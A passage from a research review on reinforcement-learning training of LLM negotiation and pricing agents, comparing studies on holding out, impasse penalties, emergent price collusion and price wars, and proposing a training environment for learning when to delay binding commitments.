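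The seller's reward was the share it captured of the gap between its cost and the list price, capped at 1. No sale earned 0, and offering to sell below cost earned −1. In the first 12 steps of training, the seller mainly learned not to sell at a loss. By step 30, it closed deals in 62% of negotiations, up from about 46%, but it did this by approaching fewer buyers and selling at prices barely above cost.

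The seller learned to hold out only after that. It approached more buyers, kept repeating the list price and waited for the richest buyer to raise its offer. By step 72, it captured about 68% of the gap in the deals it closed.

In one example, the item cost the seller $18.75 and had a list price of $34.99. The untrained seller accepted $19.00 from the first buyer it approached. The trained seller asked every buyer for the full list price. One buyer raised its offer from $10.45 to $18.00 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted.

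Talking to more buyers wasn't enough to reliably sell to the richest. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort approached almost every buyer but made only 38% of its sales to the richest, barely better than picking at random. The trained seller made 99.5% of its sales to the richest.

This is as close as any of these studies comes to training an agent to delay a commitment. The seller learned to wait until it knew more about the buyers before accepting an offer, which it could not undo. But waiting had few drawbacks in this setting. It used up messages and gave a buyer time to leave, but the item kept its full value, and the buyers could not make a binding demand while the seller waited.

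### Tougher agents, fewer deals

The table compares the trained buyer with GPT-5.4 as buyer, and the trained seller with GPT-5.1 as seller. Both GPT models used high reasoning effort.

| Trained agent and its opponents | Deals closed by trained agent | Deals closed by GPT model | Trained agent's reward | GPT model's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, facing the seller it trained against | 92.0% | 91.8% | 0.77 | 0.40 |
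| Buyer, facing a GPT-5.4 seller | 75.0% | 91.4% | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Seller, facing the buyers it trained against | 82.8% | 68.0% | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Seller, facing a more varied group of buyers | 70.7% | 95.1% | 0.54 | 0.40 |

The trained agents earned more than the GPT models in every case. They also closed at least as many deals against familiar opponents, but far fewer against unfamiliar ones. They had probably learned how far they could push particular opponents, and pushed others too far.

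In the last row, the seller faced five buyers from different stages of the buyer's training, who could choose their own opening offers. Those offers revealed more about their budgets, which made the market easier. GPT-5.1 closed many more deals than before, while the trained seller closed fewer.

The researchers call the trained seller selective because it turned down low-profit deals, but most of its failures were probably impasses that it would have done better to avoid. An unsold item earned nothing, so refusing a profitable offer made sense only if a better one followed. Another model sold the item 96% of the time in this market without ever offering to sell below cost.

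The reward formula partly explains this, because it scores a failed deal as 0 and leaves out the other side's loss. Against GPT-5.4, the trained buyer failed to reach a deal almost three times as often as the GPT buyer and still earned more than twice as much. That trade-off may suit a firm making one-off purchases, but not one that expects to need the same supplier next year.

### Making impasse cost something

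In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained sellers with a reward that penalises both impasse and delay. The sellers negotiated contracts with seven to ten terms over at most 12 rounds. The reward was between 0 and 1 for a deal, depending on how good it was for the seller, and −0.3 for an impasse. Talks that went past the ninth round incurred a small penalty, which rose to 0.05 by the twelfth.

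Penalizing every failed negotiation makes even the worst contract better than walking away. That was reasonable here because the seller had no alternative, but it would be dangerous in many markets. A buyer that can turn to a second supplier should sometimes walk away, and an agent trained with this penalty would learn not to.

The study covered four models from Google's Gemma 4 family, ranging from 2.3 to 31 billion effective parameters. When all four were trained at the same learning rate, which controls the size of each training adjustment, the gain rose from almost nothing for the smallest model to 0.078 for the largest. Tripling the rate raised the second-smallest model's gain from 0.023 to 0.089. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each model only once at each rate, and the two smaller models have a different design from the larger ones, so the apparent effect of size may have other causes.

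At the tripled rate, the largest seller almost always proposed specific terms in its first message, up from 26% of negotiations before training. Those terms would have scored 0.757 if the buyers had accepted them. The final deals scored 0.135 less, so the seller was opening high and then conceding.

For the two larger models, the buyers' losses equaled about 90% of the sellers' gains at the shared rate, but only about half at the tripled rate. The same reward can therefore lead an agent either to take more from its opponent or to find deals that create more value. A developer needs to measure both sides' results to know which happened.

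Training too aggressively caused a different problem. When Tabacof and Joglekar trained the smallest model at ten times the shared rate, it made counteroffers but conceded nothing in the negotiations that failed. The penalty for impasse evidently didn't prevent this. The model's gains came mainly against a buyer from the same model family as its training opponents.

Training doesn't always make agents hold out for more. Tabacof and Joglekar describe an earlier study by Bergemann and colleagues in which reinforcement learning restored the rate of agreement but reduced the surplus the agent captured.

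Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a small model with 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including haggling, dividing goods and scheduling meetings. They rewarded only the final outcome. Training raised the share of its opening offers as a buyer that were below its target price from 3% to 78%, which left it room to concede. When they trained a separate version for each task, the average score rose from 0.389 to 0.619. That matched GPT-5.1, though GPT-5.5 scored 0.708 without this training.

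Skills learned in one task sometimes hurt performance in another. Training on scheduling cut the model's score in haggling over Craigslist listings from 0.318 to 0.167, but training on Craigslist haggling greatly improved its performance in another price negotiation. An agent that has learned good timing in one kind of negotiation may therefore need retesting before it takes on another.

### When two trained negotiators meet

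The trained buyer took an average of 84% of the surplus in its deals with the untrained seller. If a seller had learned to demand as much and both could commit to their demands, those demands would total 168% of the surplus and they would never agree. Neither agent would learn about this risk from its training reward, because each trains against an opponent that can always concede.

The multi-buyer study provides a partial test, since all three buyers ran on the buyer model that Liu and colleagues had trained. The seller closed a deal with them only 36% of the time before its own training and 83% afterward. Once both sides had learned to be tough, they still usually reached a deal, probably because neither could make a binding demand. The buyer in the $32.50 sale opened very low but raised its offer when the seller wouldn't move. If code had enforced a low limit on the buyer's offers, there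 would have been no sale.

The buyers also stopped learning before the seller started, so only the seller could adapt to the other side. None of these studies trained an LLM buyer and an LLM seller together. Tabacof and Joglekar list this among the things they didn't test.

Such encounters can be unpredictable. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained small LLMs to set prices for one of two competing firms. The other firm followed a fixed program that usually charged a high price but often undercut its rival. They ran the training nine times, changing only the random choices involved, and then paired each model with a copy of itself. Seven pairs kept prices well above the competitive level. In the other two pairs, the copies undercut each other into a price war.

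All nine models had trained against the same program, so their training results didn't show which of them would fight their own copies. A developer would have to pair each model with a copy of itself to find out.

Self-play wouldn't necessarily fix this. In Tran and Yu's study, pricing agents trained against copies of themselves learned a fixed markup over cost and ignored their rivals. The copies never systematically undercut each other, so the agents had no incentive to learn how to respond to undercutting. Similarly, two copies of a negotiator that never makes binding demands can't learn from each other how to handle them.

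### Why waiting may go unlearned

An agent must sometimes wait during training to learn when waiting helps. If it accepts every early offer, it never sees the better offers it would have received later.

Tran and Yu found this problem in the pricing game. The best response to the rival's price cuts was a costly price war, which would have stopped the cuts for the next ten periods. Over a 16-period game, fighting such wars would have earned about 5% more than matching the cuts. None of the nine models learned this response. Each tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a price cut.

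The main obstacle was that the models didn't try a price war often enough, not that its benefit was delayed. Tran and Yu calculated that an early price war would have received a much higher reward than matching the cut, so training would have reinforced it. Using larger models may not solve this, since untrained models with up to 32 billion parameters also chose a price war at most 1.5% of the time.

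The same thing could easily happen with waiting. Liu and colleagues' buyer played about 31,000 negotiations in training. Suppose each contained one moment when waiting would have helped, and the buyer had a 0.05% chance of waiting at that moment, which is within the range for price wars. It would have waited only about 15 times. Waiting through several rounds is even harder to discover. An agent with a 10% chance of refusing in each round will refuse three times in a row only once in 1,000 attempts.

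An agent that tries only short waits can also learn the wrong lesson. If a seller improves its offer only after three refusals, an agent that refuses once and then accepts gets the same price a round later. Training will then discourage refusing, even though refusing three times would have brought a better offer.

Hua and colleagues had a similar problem with low opening offers. Their untrained model made them so rarely on Craigslist that reinforcement learning alone failed to improve its results. Reinforcement learning worked once they had trained the model on examples of good bargaining. A designer could likewise start by training an agent on examples of well-timed waiting. These should also include cases where the agent was right to commit immediately, or it may learn that waiting is always best.

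Another approach is to force the behaviour during training. Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of a model's responses to a price cut with a price war, and trained the model as if it had chosen the war itself. All four models trained this way learned to start price wars on their own, but three did so only in situations like those where the researchers had forced them.

Trying every option at random works too, but slowly. A simple learning program that experimented with every price learned to use price wars in 49 of 50 runs when it had 30 times as much experience as the LLMs, but in only one of 50 when it had the same amount.

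Putting the right answer in the prompt worked less well. When Tran and Yu added to the prompt a price low enough to start a price war, most of the trained models they tested charged it from the first period, before their rival had done anything. An instruction to "consider waiting" could similarly produce an agent that always waits.

### A proposed training environment

None of these six studies directly trained an agent to delay an irrevocable demand. The LLM negotiators could bind themselves only by accepting an offer, and the agents in the Markov Commitment Games only if everyone agreed. No study let an agent take more time to think at the risk that its opponent would commit first.

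The following environment would combine these features. It is a proposal, and nobody has tested it.

In each round, the agent can make an offer, accept one, think, or bind itself to a minimum share that the program enforces. The other side learns of a binding demand one round later, so both sides can bind themselves before either knows that the other has. Some commitments should be revocable for a fee, so that the agent learns to tell them apart from irrevocable ones.

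The agent can spend a round investigating the other side's costs, but this uses computing, shrinks the surplus, and gives the opponent time to bind itself. The earlier example of a seller whose cost is either 20 or 60 would make a good first exercise because the right answer is known. Whether the agent should investigate depends on how likely it is to still be able to bind itself afterwards, so the environment should vary this chance and give the agent some evidence about it, such as how quickly previous sellers bound themselves. If the agent always investigates, or never does, it hasn't learned when to wait.

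**The agent should train against varied opponents.** Some should give way easily, some should make enforced demands, and some should be copies or earlier versions of the agent. They should also come from several model families. The mix should roughly match the opponents it will meet in practice, because an agent that trains mostly against soft opponents will learn to demand too much, and one that trains mostly against firm opponents will learn to give in.

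Training should penalize the agent for ending without a deal only when some deal would have left both sides better off, so that it can still learn to walk away from a bad one. The training program can check this because it knows both sides' limits.

The Chicken table illustrates what such a penalty could do. Suppose training deducts 30 points of reward from each side for a clash, although the real payoff is still zero. In equilibrium, two copies would each demand 80 in 37.5% of games instead of 60%. Clashes would fall from 36% of games to 14%, and each side's average real payoff would rise from 32 to 43.

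But the penalty would also make the agent easier to exploit. Against a seller that makes a binding demand half the time, the agent would do best by demanding 80, which would give it 40 on average. With the penalty, it would learn to stay flexible, which would give it 35 on average. The designer should therefore set the penalty no higher than necessary, and reduce it if the agent will mostly face opponents trained without one.

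**Forced waiting.** Early in training, the program should make the agent wait about one in ten times it is about to commit, sometimes for several rounds. It should do this at different stages of the negotiation and against every kind of opponent, since most of Tran and Yu's models didn't apply the lesson in new situations. The program can then phase out the forced waits and check whether the agent still waits when it should.

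The designer should train several agents separately, then pair them with one another and with copies of themselves, using binding demands. Training should also continue well after the deal rate first looks good. By step 30, the seller in the multi-buyer study had learned to close deals but not yet to wait for better ones.
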